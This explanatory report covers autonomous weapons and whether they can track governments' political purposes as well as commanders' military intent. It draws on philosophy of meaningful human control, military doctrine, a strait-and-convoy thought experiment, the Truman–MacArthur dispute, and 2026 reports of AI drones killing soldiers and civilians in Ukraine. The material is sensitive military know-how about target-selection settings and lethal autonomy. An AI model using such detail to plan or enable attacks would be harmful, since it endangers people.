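# Political objectives and escalation control as reasons above commander's intent for autonomous weapons

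## Autonomous weapons and the chain of command from government to battlefield

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. Governments use armed force to achieve political objectives, such as restoring a border or reopening a shipping lane, and they usually also want to avoid something, such as a wider war. These objectives reach the battlefield through a chain of command, in which each level turns the aims of the level above into more specific orders. A soldier at the end of the chain often knows what the war is about and can hold fire when an attack would plainly damage its purpose. An autonomous weapon acts on what its designers built into it and what its operators entered before launch. This raises the question of whether such a weapon can respond to the political reasons for an operation, or only to the military instructions that officers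 derive from them. The question matters to philosophers who study meaningful human control, the requirement that humans, not computers, remain in control of and responsible for decisions to use force. It also matters to strategists who study escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

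Most governments and scholars start from the definition of an autonomous weapon in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes a weapon that a supervisor can override, as long as it would fire without the supervisor doing anything. People still design the weapon, decide where and when to switch it on, and often specify the kinds of object it may attack, but they do not choose the particular object.

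That test separates weapons that look much alike. A missile that flies to an area, searches it and picks out a tank is autonomous, but one that a pilot has locked onto a tank is not, even if it steers itself. Cheap one-way attack drones may or may not be autonomous. The United States first used its LUCAS drone, which engineers copied from the Iranian Shahed-136, in strikes on Iran in February 2026 (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). A drone of that type can fly to coordinates that a person typed in, so its use is not evidence that a machine picked a target.

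Diplomats have settled on similar wording. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. In a draft of December 2025, the CCW GGE (2025) described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft also covers weapons whose target parameters a human operator sets, such as a drone instructed to look for fuel tanks. The group's Dutch chair told delegates that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

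Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that these definitions cover landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, all of which armed forces have had for decades. A mine selects its target by pressure. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence, uses an object's speed and heading to determine whether it threatens the ship, and in automatic mode it opens fire by itself. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the emissions of enemy radars. Israel's Harpy, an early loitering munition, also attacks radars, but it circles over an area until one switches on, then dives at it. The newest of these weapons are small drones that use a camera and image-recognition software to search for vehicles, equipment or people.

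For political control, the differences within this range matter more than the shared label. A Phalanx gun stays on its ship, fires at things that are already approaching, and has a crew a few metres away who can turn it off. A loitering drone may spend hours over foreign territory, perhaps with no radio link. The more time passes between the last human decision and the strike, the more the political situation can change.

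In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence adopted a much stricter definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that such wording lets a government deny owning autonomous weapons by defining them as something nobody has built. They also criticise a 2022 definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which requires a weapon to be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. They argue that such a weapon could not pass the legal review that international law requires before a state fields a new weapon, so adopting the definition would settle the question of legality before anyone had debated it. They find the broad definition unsatisfactory too because, read literally,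 it includes a military dog or a propaganda chatbot that picks its own audience. They propose a broad base definition to which lawyers and officers add details for each type of system.

This report uses the broad definition because it matches the weapons that exist. The abandoned British wording is still useful because it included an ability that the broad definition leaves out, which is understanding why someone wants a target attacked. A landmine can pick a target without that understanding.

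### The levels of war

Military doctrine, the official principles that armed forces teach and plan by, divides the direction of war into levels. Suppose, for example, that a country's trade passes through a strait, and a neighbour's armed speedboats have closed it.

At the political level, the head of government and ministers decide whether to use force at all, for what end, and at what risk. Here they decide that merchant ships must sail again and that the neighbour's powerful ally must stay out of the fighting. They give the armed forces an objective and some limits, and allocate ships, aircraft and time. At the strategic level, the defence ministry and the chiefs of staff turn this into military objectives, which are to drive the speedboats out of the strait but leave the ports on the neighbour's mainland alone. They assign forces and put a commander in charge of the region.

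That commander works at the operational level, which connects single battles to the aims of the war. The commander plans the sequence of a campaign, such as clearing mines in the first week and escorting convoys in the second, and gives each unit a mission, an area and a period. At the tactical level, ship captains and pilots fight the engagements and decide which boat to hit, when, and with what.

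US joint doctrine has three levels and treats the national leadership as part of the strategic one, while other accounts put a separate political level on top. None of them defines a level by the size of an event. Firing one missile can be a tactical act with strategic consequences. In 1999 the American general Charles Krulak coined the phrase "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose decision on one street could affect a whole campaign.

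Reasons tend to drop out as orders pass down the chain of command. The ministers in the example worry about the ally, but a pilot may see only a line on a chart that aircraft must not cross, with no explanation. This is mostly a strength, because a pilot who had to reason about alliance politics before each shot would be slow and often wrong. But it also means that the people closest to the shooting work from a simplified version of what the government wants, produced before the fighting started.

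### Commander's intent

Armies rely mainly on commander's intent to guide subordinates when a plan no longer fits events. It is a commander's short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. In the US Army's planning manual, *The Operations Process* (2019), the statement has three parts. The purpose is what the operation is for in the larger scheme. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do. The end state is the intended condition of the enemy, the ground and the civilian population when the operation is over. Army guidance favours a few sentences that leaders two levels down can remember.

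The admiral in the strait might write that the purpose is to let merchant ships pass without fear of attack, the key tasks are to escort every convoy and keep the speedboats away from the lane, and the end state is normal traffic with the speedboats back in harbour. If the plan sends a captain to patrol the northern channel and fog pushes the merchant ships south, the captain goes south despite the orders, without waiting for permission, because the intent is to protect those ships.

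American and British doctrine calls the practice of delegating decisions to subordinates mission command. It goes back to the Prussian and German armies, whose officers expected subordinates to choose their own means of reaching a given aim. Forces delegate because radio links fail, enemies jam them, and headquarters learns of changes later than the people fighting. A commander who wants subordinates to act well under those conditions has to give them the reason along with the task.

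A statement this brief works only because the captain reading it already knows what a merchant ship is worth, roughly what the war is about, and that the admiral would not want a ferry rammed to keep a convoy on time. Nobody writes such things down. Commander's intent is also only a military commander's statement about a military operation, a limit that officers seldom need to think about. The admiral's version above does not mention the neighbour's ally, though keeping that ally out of the war was half of what the ministers wanted.

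### Rules of engagement

Such limits usually reach subordinates separately from commander's intent, through rules of engagement. These are directives from competent authority stating when, where, against whom and how force may be used. Intent describes the result a subordinate should achieve, and the rules limit the force that may be used to achieve it. The rules must stay within the law of armed conflict and are often narrower, since a government may forbid an attack that would be legal but unwise.

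In the strait, the rules might declare the armed speedboats hostile, which allows crews to attack them on sight. The rules might also forbid firing into the neighbour's territorial waters and require the minister's personal approval for any strike on land. Other common rules specify how certain a crew must be of a target's identity, or which weapons it may use near civilians.

In the United States, the secretary of defense approves standing rules of engagement for all forces. Commanders add or request further measures for a particular operation, some of which need the approval of the secretary or the president. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, authorises the rules for an alliance operation, and individual members often add their own restrictions. Lower commanders can generally tighten the rules they receive but cannot loosen them. A cabinet can therefore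 use the rules to exercise political control over units as small as a single gun crew.

A human crew receives both the commander's intent and the rules, and interprets each in light of the other. An autonomous weapon of the kinds described above receives only settings that its operators derive from the intent and the rules, such as a class of target, an area, a period, and perhaps a confidence level below which the weapon must not attack.

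### What armed forces were using by late 2026

Militaries routinely used defensive guns, interceptors and radar-hunting munitions long before 2026. The news that year was about drones that use onboard AI to find targets on the ground.

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* published the first report of fully autonomous drones killing soldiers. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the magazine about a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, cut their communications link around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI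 and struck without human involvement in the final decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) reports that at least two combatants died and quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The account comes from one drone maker. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Ukraine's official position is that it fields no system that selects and engages targets without human involvement. The account is best treated as a credible report of a single test.

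The evidence for a Russian case is firmer, because investigators had the wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. *The New York Times* reported the findings on 24 August, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relayed them the next day. The drone was a Molniya, a small craft shaped like a model aeroplane. Inside it, investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition code that they could still read (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Nvidia does not sell that computer in Russia, but resellers do (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the station, Castellanos-Jankiewicz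 writes, and had no link to it in flight. It failed to clear a building and blew up beside civilians who were sheltering. The drone fits the definition that the UN experts drafted, which covers weapons whose target parameters a human sets, though "fully autonomous" overstates the independence of a machine that people had aimed at one site and one kind of object.

Western forces have moved in the same direction with more human preparation. In September 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) described a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map drawn by a human. The same month, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American formations must assume they "will be hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). On 30 September,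 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). US policy still calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and France insists on a human in the decision-making loop (Al-Monitor, 2026, *'A moral red line'?*). Russia told the treaty's members in September that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

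No binding international rule specific to autonomous weapons is in force. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that nations ended a week of talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026 by agreeing to work on a possible accord until 2028. It also reports that, according to activists there, drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances but were not widely deployed. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to adopt more of these drones, since a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy blocks the signal, but without a link it cannot receive a new order.

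### The problem

A weapon can follow every instruction its operators gave it and still defeat the purpose of those instructions. In the strait example, the admiral's staff launch drones on Monday with instructions to sink armed speedboats inside a marked area until Friday. On Wednesday the neighbour's government agrees, through a mediator, to give up the blockade, and its boats start for home across the marked area. The drones sink them. The strikes follow the drones' instructions and the rules of engagement, which had declared those boats hostile, and they fit the admiral's intent to clear the lane. But the neighbour concludes that the offer of talks was a trick, its ally joins the war, and the strait stays closed, even though no drone malfunctioned and no officer disobeyed an order.

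## What it means for a weapon to track a reason

The drones in the strait example did what the admiral's staff had set them to do, so in one sense people controlled them. But by Wednesday the ministers who had ordered the operation wanted something different, and the drones would have attacked the boats anyway. The drones lacked a relation to the ministers' reasons that philosophers of technology call tracking. A system tracks a person's reason if its behaviour responds to that reason and would change if the reason changed.

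*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) made tracking one of two conditions for meaningful human control. Diplomats and campaigners were already using the phrase, but they had no theory detailed enough to help lawyers draft rules or engineers write specifications. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Researchers still use both conditions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies them to drone swarms in emergencies, without requiring anyone to direct each drone.

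### The two conditions

The conditions come from a debate about free will. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza (2012) describe the kind of control that makes a person responsible for an action, which they call guidance control. The action must come from a mechanism that responds to reasons, and the mechanism must be the person's own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone collapse in the street may know that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. He lacks guidance control because his phobia determines what he does, whatever reasons he recognises. Someone who decides a serious matter by tossing a coin is still responsible, because they knowingly chose to rely on the coin.

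This theory suits machines because it does not require a responsible person to cause each effect directly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as one part of the mechanism through which people act, along with its sensors, its operators and the procedures they follow. They ask whether the whole mechanism responds to human reasons.

To make "responds" precise, they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you turn on a Wimbledon final, see Federer beat Nadal, and switch off. But rain had stopped play while you were making coffee, and you were watching a recording of the previous year's final between the same two players. Play then resumes and Federer wins. Your belief that he won this year's final is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. Nozick therefore requires, besides true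 belief, that you would not believe the thing if it were false and would believe it if it were true.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same two tests to a weapon. The system must report children at the target if there are any, and report none if there are none. It must also respond to the reasons of the people in charge, so that it would attack if they had reason to go ahead and would not if they had reason to call off the attack. No system passes in every imaginable case, so people must decide how reliable a system has to be for a given use.

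A system can also give right answers by tracking the wrong thing. In one well-known experiment, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did so by looking for snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

Tracing deals with harm that nobody could have prevented at the moment it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a collision, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. With a weapon, we trace it back to whoever built, approved or launched the weapon, provided that person understood it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can reliably meet this standard, because a general would have to know how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the law in a particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether the staff could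 switch it off in time. They also describe a gap that can arise when programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon, so that nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a weapon to track human reasons but do not say whose. A system can meet this condition without responding to its operator if it responds well enough to its designers, to legislators or to policymakers. It can also meet the condition while serving a bad purpose. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict but launches it anyway, in an unlawful attack, to gain an advantage. The weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are wrong, and she is clearly to blame.

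If a weapon can satisfy the condition by tracking only some people in the chain of command, tracking the commander alone might be enough. Armed forces already expect subordinates to work from their commander's intent rather than their own reading of government policy. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this arrangement to machines. It argues that "control" assumes a person who manages a machine move by move, and that armed forces should aim for meaningful human command, modelled on mission command. A weapon that faithfully tracked its commander's intent would seem to do all that a commander could ask.

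Their complaint about micromanagement does not apply to the tracking condition, which people can satisfy from far away and long beforehand. But the condition covers only *relevant* reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that whose reasons are relevant is a moral judgement on which people may disagree. If the government's reasons are relevant too, a weapon can track its commander's reasons perfectly and still fail the condition.

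### A convoy and a five-mile line

Suppose autonomous patrol boats escort a convoy through the strait. The admiral has set them to keep armed craft at least five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) from the merchant ships, because the enemy's rockets have a range of about four nautical miles. The patrol boats warn any armed craft that approaches and sink it if it crosses the five-mile line. The admiral does not want them to guess intentions, since a boat that seems to be leaving can turn round and cover the last mile to rocket range in a couple of minutes.

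Meanwhile, the leaders of the two countries privately agree that the enemy's boats may go home along the convoy's route, which is the only channel free of mines. They keep the agreement secret so opponents on either side cannot wreck it, and they have not yet told the admiral. An enemy crew sets off for home, ignores the warning because it trusts the agreement, and comes within 4.8 miles of the convoy. The patrol boats sink its boat.

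The tracking test consists in changing one thing at a time and working out what the patrol boats would have done.

| What is different | What the patrol boats do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy boat carries no weapons | Hold fire | They track this fact |
| The admiral wants a three-mile line and has set one | Hold fire, because the boat is 4.8 miles away | They track the admiral's reason |
| The leaders never make the agreement | Sink the boat, exactly as before | They do not track the leaders' reason |

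The patrol boats behave the same way with or without the agreement. Even if the enemy boat had happened to pass six miles from the convoy, the leaders would have got what they wanted only by luck, just as the tennis viewer was right only by luck.

Tracing does not fill the gap. The admiral understood the patrol boats and accepted responsibility for them, but could not have foreseen what this sinking would do to the talks. The leaders could have foreseen it, but may never have heard of the five-mile line.

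Tracking is a property of the whole system, so the fault need not lie in the patrol boats. A call from the ministry to the admiral would have been enough if the admiral could still reach the boats. A human captain would not have known of the agreement either, but captains have other ways of learning what their government wants. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which deals with AI agents in general and not with weapons, observe that human subordinates absorb their organisation's wider purposes through training, shared habits and conversation. A manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. An AI agent has no such professional upbringing, so people have to spell out the wider purposes for it in advance. A captain who saw a column of boats heading home with covered launchers might suspect a deal and radio for instructions, though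 this would mean doing the guessing that the admiral had ruled out.

Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, rejects the idea that a weapon must track moral reasons. If a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to visit his office, he has a moral reason to turn up the thermostat. The thermostat cannot register that reason, yet he controls it. Even if he could change the setting only early in the morning, he would still be in control, and if he failed to allow for his colleague, the fault would be his own for forgetting. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is using it criminally but still controls it. Wood adds that international law nowhere requires weapons to track reasons. He thinks people control a weapon if they understand it well enough, and limit its use tightly enough beforehand, for it to extend their will. By that standard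 the patrol boats were under control throughout, because they carried out the admiral's will.

Part of this objection fails, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the thermostat and its owner together respond to reasons. But the thermostat with a morning-only setting is a fair comparison for a weapon that has lost its radio link. The owner could have thought of the colleague over breakfast, whereas the leaders could not have asked for a setting that allowed for their agreement, because they had not yet made it when the patrol boats sailed. Wood shows that the admiral controls the weapon, but not that the government does. He also points out that we do not lose control of a gun because wind deflects the bullet. A change in what the government wants is different from wind, because the control is supposed to serve the government's wishes.

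### The proximity scale

If both the admiral's reasons and the leaders' reasons count, the system needs a way to order them. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) proposes a scale, developed for cars with both manual and autopilot modes, that ranks reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action, such as the intention to steer right. Distal reasons are more remote and complex, such as the plan to get home safely. The norms of a society, which governments express in laws, are more distal than any individual's plans. A single turn of the wheel may serve a driver's intentions to leave the motorway, get home, sleep early and do well at work the next day.

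The scale builds on a model of driving by the psychologist John Michon, who distinguished strategic, tactical and operational tasks. The levels of war have the same names, but in a different order. Michon's operational level is the lowest and covers braking and steering, whereas an operational commander runs a campaign.

Only the relative position of reasons on the scale matters. A driver on Earth who wants to steer a Mars rover away from a crater has to wait about fourteen minutes for it to respond, but that intention is still more proximal than the purpose of the trip. Delay matters more for a weapon than this example suggests because any of the reasons may change while the weapon is out of contact, even though their order stays the same.

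Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The car tracked his proximal reasons well, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But it did not track his plan to arrive safely, because its sensors missed the lorry and it did not slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings to stay alert. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, if it makes the system respond to distal reasons that it would otherwise miss. Likewise, a patrol boat that could take account of the leaders' agreement would be under fuller human control than a simpler one that could not.

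To show how a designer might use the scale, they give an example rule in two parts:

1. The system acts on a proximal reason whenever no more distal reason conflicts with it, and not otherwise.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, the system responds to the most proximal.

In one of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's stories, Lucy insists on driving herself home through fog. The car lets her until her steering would take her into a wreck she has not seen. It then swerves, because getting home safely is a more distal reason than her steering. In another story, John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and tries to accelerate past it because he does not feel like helping. The car overrides him and pulls over, because the legal duty to help accident victims is more distal than his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not claim that every car should work like this. They say that other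 rules could give drivers more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

In the convoy case, the most proximal reason is to sink this boat. The admiral's reason is more distant: to keep armed craft out of rocket range. The leaders' reason, to let the enemy go home, is more distant still. Sinking the boat conflicts with the leaders' reason, so the first part of the rule excludes it. The second part then selects the most proximal reason that remains, such as steering between the enemy boat and the merchant ships, which gives the leaders the result they wanted.

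The weapon tracks the agreement only if something in the system represents it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio anticipate the objection that a machine would have to understand reasons to notice that they conflict. They reply that the people in the system can do the understanding, or that designers can build in the right response. Building in the response works for John's car, which only needs to recognise a wreck. Specifying what would provoke a foreign government is much harder, although engineers have proposed ways of loading some political limits into a weapon before launch.

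The rule can also make a weapon useless. Almost any shot conflicts to some degree with the aim of keeping a war small. Patrol boats that applied the rule strictly to that aim might never fire, even though the leaders also want the convoy protected. Armed forces avoid this by turning their leaders' broad aims into rules of engagement.

A deeper difficulty is that the scale measures a reason's distance from the action, not the authority behind it. The admiral's hope of promotion may be far removed from the order to fire, and may even explain the admiral's support for the five-mile line, but nobody thinks a weapon should put it first. The rule gives a sensible answer in the convoy case because the most distant reason happens to be the government's. That reason has priority because the government has authority over its armed forces, not because it is further from the patrol boats.

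### Good reasons and actual reasons

So far, "the leaders' reason" has meant whatever moves the leaders. Philosophers usually distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016). Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and does not want to get wet. This belief and desire are her motivating reason. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, because normative reasons are facts and her belief is false. Both kinds of reason can occur anywhere on the proximity scale.

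Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons only. The tracking condition gets much of its appeal from theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's, and those theories must be about normative reasons. A drug addict with an irresistible craving still acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes that the drug will provide it. She lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. Responding to motivating reasons is therefore not enough for control.

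The leaders in the convoy case want the patrol boats to hold fire because they believe that sinking a retreating boat would provoke the neighbour and bring its powerful ally into the war. Suppose the ally has in fact already decided to stay out whatever happens. Then the leaders have a motivating reason to spare the boat, but the normative reason they believe they have does not exist. A weapon that tracked only normative reasons could sink a boat they had decided to spare. Most people would call that a loss of political control, even if the leaders' judgement was poor.

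Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, makes a similar point about a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse.

A defender of Veluwenkamp can answer that a legitimate government's decision is itself a reason to obey it. There would then be a good reason for the patrol boats to hold fire even when the leaders' fears are groundless. This reply preserves an advantage of Veluwenkamp's view. A commander's wish to launch an unlawful attack is still not a good reason, so a weapon that carried it out would no longer satisfy the tracking condition. But the reply also means that the patrol boats mainly track the government's decision, and only to a small extent its merits.

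Veluwenkamp raises a further problem. Some reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that if they are reasons for one person, they are reasons for everyone. The standard example is the utilitarian reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. If all reasons were like this, we could know that a system tracks good reasons without knowing whose reasons it tracks or who is responsible for what it does. Avoiding a wider war is plausibly an agent-neutral reason, because the president of the neighbouring country has it as much as the leaders who sent the patrol boats do. Even if a weapon responded to this reason, that would not show that its own government controlled it.

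Veluwenkamp suggests three responses. Defenders of the tracking condition could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, return to motivating reasons, or use tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility. He finds the last most plausible. Baum and colleagues instead tie reasons to roles. A supervisor has a duty to mentor her students because she is their supervisor, so a system that tracks this duty tracks a reason that belongs to her. In the same way, avoiding provocation is the leaders' reason because of the office they hold, even if everyone else has cause to want the same thing. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone occupies a definite role. Armed forces have many definite roles, but the patrol boats are under both an admiral and a government, and each has reasons that come with its role.

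### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even a weapon with complete information about everyone's reasons might not be able to work out what to do. Kozlovski argues that reasons often fail to settle a choice, and calls this reasons underdetermination. The argument relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people usually have several options that reason permits and none that it requires. In Raz's example, someone must choose between a lifelong career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, but they are not exactly equal in value either. If they were, a small pay rise for lawyers would settle the choice, and it might not.

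Political choices are often like this. The leaders in the convoy case want to keep the merchant ships safe and avoid provoking the neighbour. Letting armed boats pass within rocket range helps avoid provocation but puts the ships at some risk. Suppose new intelligence makes that risk slightly lower. A leader who was torn before might well still be torn. If so, the two options were not equally balanced, because a slight improvement would have broken the tie, and a more careful calculation would not have produced an answer.

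Kozlovski uses the point against both accounts above. Veluwenkamp's restriction to good reasons does not help, because good reasons often fail to settle the choice. The proximity scale seems to help only if designers can give each reason a number, but many reasons share no unit of measurement. Kozlovski imagines soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages. Their commanding officer could negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice, deterrence and reconciliation. Software could score each consideration and calculate the ideal response, but Kozlovski regards this calculation as absurd.

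Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters and that proximity is not an absolute value. Their example rule always favors the more distal reason, meaning the one further from the action, so it never weighs reasons against each other. It gives no answer when two conflicting reasons are equally distal. For example, keeping ships safe and avoiding provocation are both aims of the same government, and neither is further from the action than the other. This is the kind of conflict that political leaders most often have to resolve.

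Kozlovski mentions several remedies without settling on one. A system could detect such cases and pass them to a human, but it will be of limited use if they are common. A patrol boat also cannot wait indefinitely for an answer, and whatever it does in the meantime amounts to a choice between the two aims. Designers could instead make a vague standard more precise, for instance by defining "provoking" as firing on any boat heading away from the convoy. This gives the weapon a definite instruction, but the definition is arbitrary, and it would also protect a boat that turns away in order to attack from another side.

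The remaining remedy comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that when reasons do not settle a choice, a person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. A would-be clarinettist who commits to music gains a reason to practise. This describes the leaders' agreement well. Before it, letting the boats go and keeping them away were both defensible, and a machine that knew everything about the country's aims could not have deduced which the leaders would choose. The agreement gave them a strong reason to let the boats go, but they made it in a private conversation after the patrol boats sailed.

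## Why political purpose outranks commander's intent

In the convoy case, the leaders' agreement outweighs the admiral's five-mile line because a government has authority over its armed forces. An American delegate proposed a less demanding standard in 2019, telling the UN experts on autonomous weapons that the key issue was whether "machines help effectuate the intention of commanders and the operators of weapon systems", as Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, recounts. The patrol boats met that standard. The case for asking more of them has four premises and a conclusion:

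1. A use of force needs a political purpose to justify it.
2. Commander's intent is a summary of part of that purpose, written on a particular date.
3. Human subordinates can often supply what the summary leaves out, because they share background knowledge with the people who wrote it.
4. A weapon that has only the summary, or settings derived from it, cannot do this.
5. A weapon can therefore carry out its commander's intent exactly and still defeat the purpose of the operation.

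### Clausewitz on what war is for

The first premise comes from the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz, who called war a continuation of politics by other means in *On War* (1832). *Political Control Over the Use of Force* (Nielsen, 2001) explains the reasoning. In tactics, trained troops are the means and victory is the end. In strategy, battles are the means and the ends are whatever leads to the peace the government wants, so winning a battle has value only as a step towards that peace. If sinking two speedboats would bring the neighbour to the negotiating table, sinking twenty is wasteful, and may be harmful if it brings in the ally.

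Clausewitz concluded that political direction must continue throughout a war, because events change what governments want from it. He rejected the view that politicians start a war and then leave it to run by its own rules. Such a war, he wrote, would resemble a mine, which explodes only in the way fixed when it was set. The same comparison is fair for an autonomous weapon that has lost its radio link.

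Clausewitz wrote that political considerations do not determine where sentries are posted or patrols go, but that they influence the planning of wars and campaigns, and often of battles. Nielsen finds no fixed line in his work between political and military matters. She also notes his view that political and military perspectives converge in the most intense wars and diverge in wars for small stakes. If so, a weapon that responds only to military aims does the least political harm when a country is fighting for survival, and is most dangerous in a limited war like the one in the strait.

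The argument so far is only that political direction works better. Clausewitz's standard was strategic effectiveness, and by that standard a general who understood a war better than the president might be entitled to overrule him. Democratic theory gives a separate reason for political control. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) describes a nested delegation, in which the public lends authority to the government, which lends some of it to the armed forces. An officer who acts against the government's wishes is therefore using borrowed authority for a purpose the lender has refused. This holds even when the government is mistaken, because civilians, as the political scientist Peter Feaver put it, "have a right to be wrong".

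### Truman and MacArthur

Both grounds applied in the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by late September a United Nations force under the American general Douglas MacArthur had driven the invaders back. President Harry Truman let MacArthur pursue them into the North but wanted to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war. On 27 September the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, told MacArthur to use only Korean ground troops near the Chinese and Soviet borders. Two days later the defense secretary, George Marshall, made the directive less clear by telling MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically". On 24 October MacArthur ordered American units to advance toward the border too. When the Joint Chiefs objected, he cited military necessity and Marshall's message.

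An American regiment reached the Yalu, the river that forms most of the border with China, on 21 November. Within days a huge Chinese offensive drove the UN force into retreat. MacArthur's order had cancelled a restraint that Washington had adopted for political reasons, and it left his troops badly exposed. It had not brought China into the war, since Chinese troops had begun crossing the river on 19 October. A colonel who loyally followed MacArthur's intent would have gone to the river, and so would an autonomous vehicle with the same orders. The second premise is therefore too favorable to commander's intent, which may contradict the government's purpose as well as abbreviate it.

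Truman then settled for a limited war and a negotiated end, while MacArthur wanted to blockade and bomb China. In March 1951 the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that the president was about to propose talks. On 24 March MacArthur issued his own public statement, which hinted at carrying the war into China and offered to meet the enemy commander in the field. Truman shelved the proposal, and on 11 April he dismissed MacArthur. Eight days later the general told Congress that "War's very object is victory". Clausewitz had held that victory is the aim of tactics but not of war as a whole.

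### Huntington and Cohen on the details

Scholars of civil-military relations agree that Truman had the right to dismiss MacArthur, but they disagree about how far down the chain of command political leaders should intervene. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) recommended "objective control", in which officers stay out of politics and civilians in return leave them wide freedom in operations and tactics. Huntington still placed policy above military judgement. Blankshain quotes his view that officers must carry out a government decision even if it "runs violently counter" to their own judgement. FPRI's *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (2013) reproduces a passage in which he writes that a professional officer corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" that gains legitimate authority.

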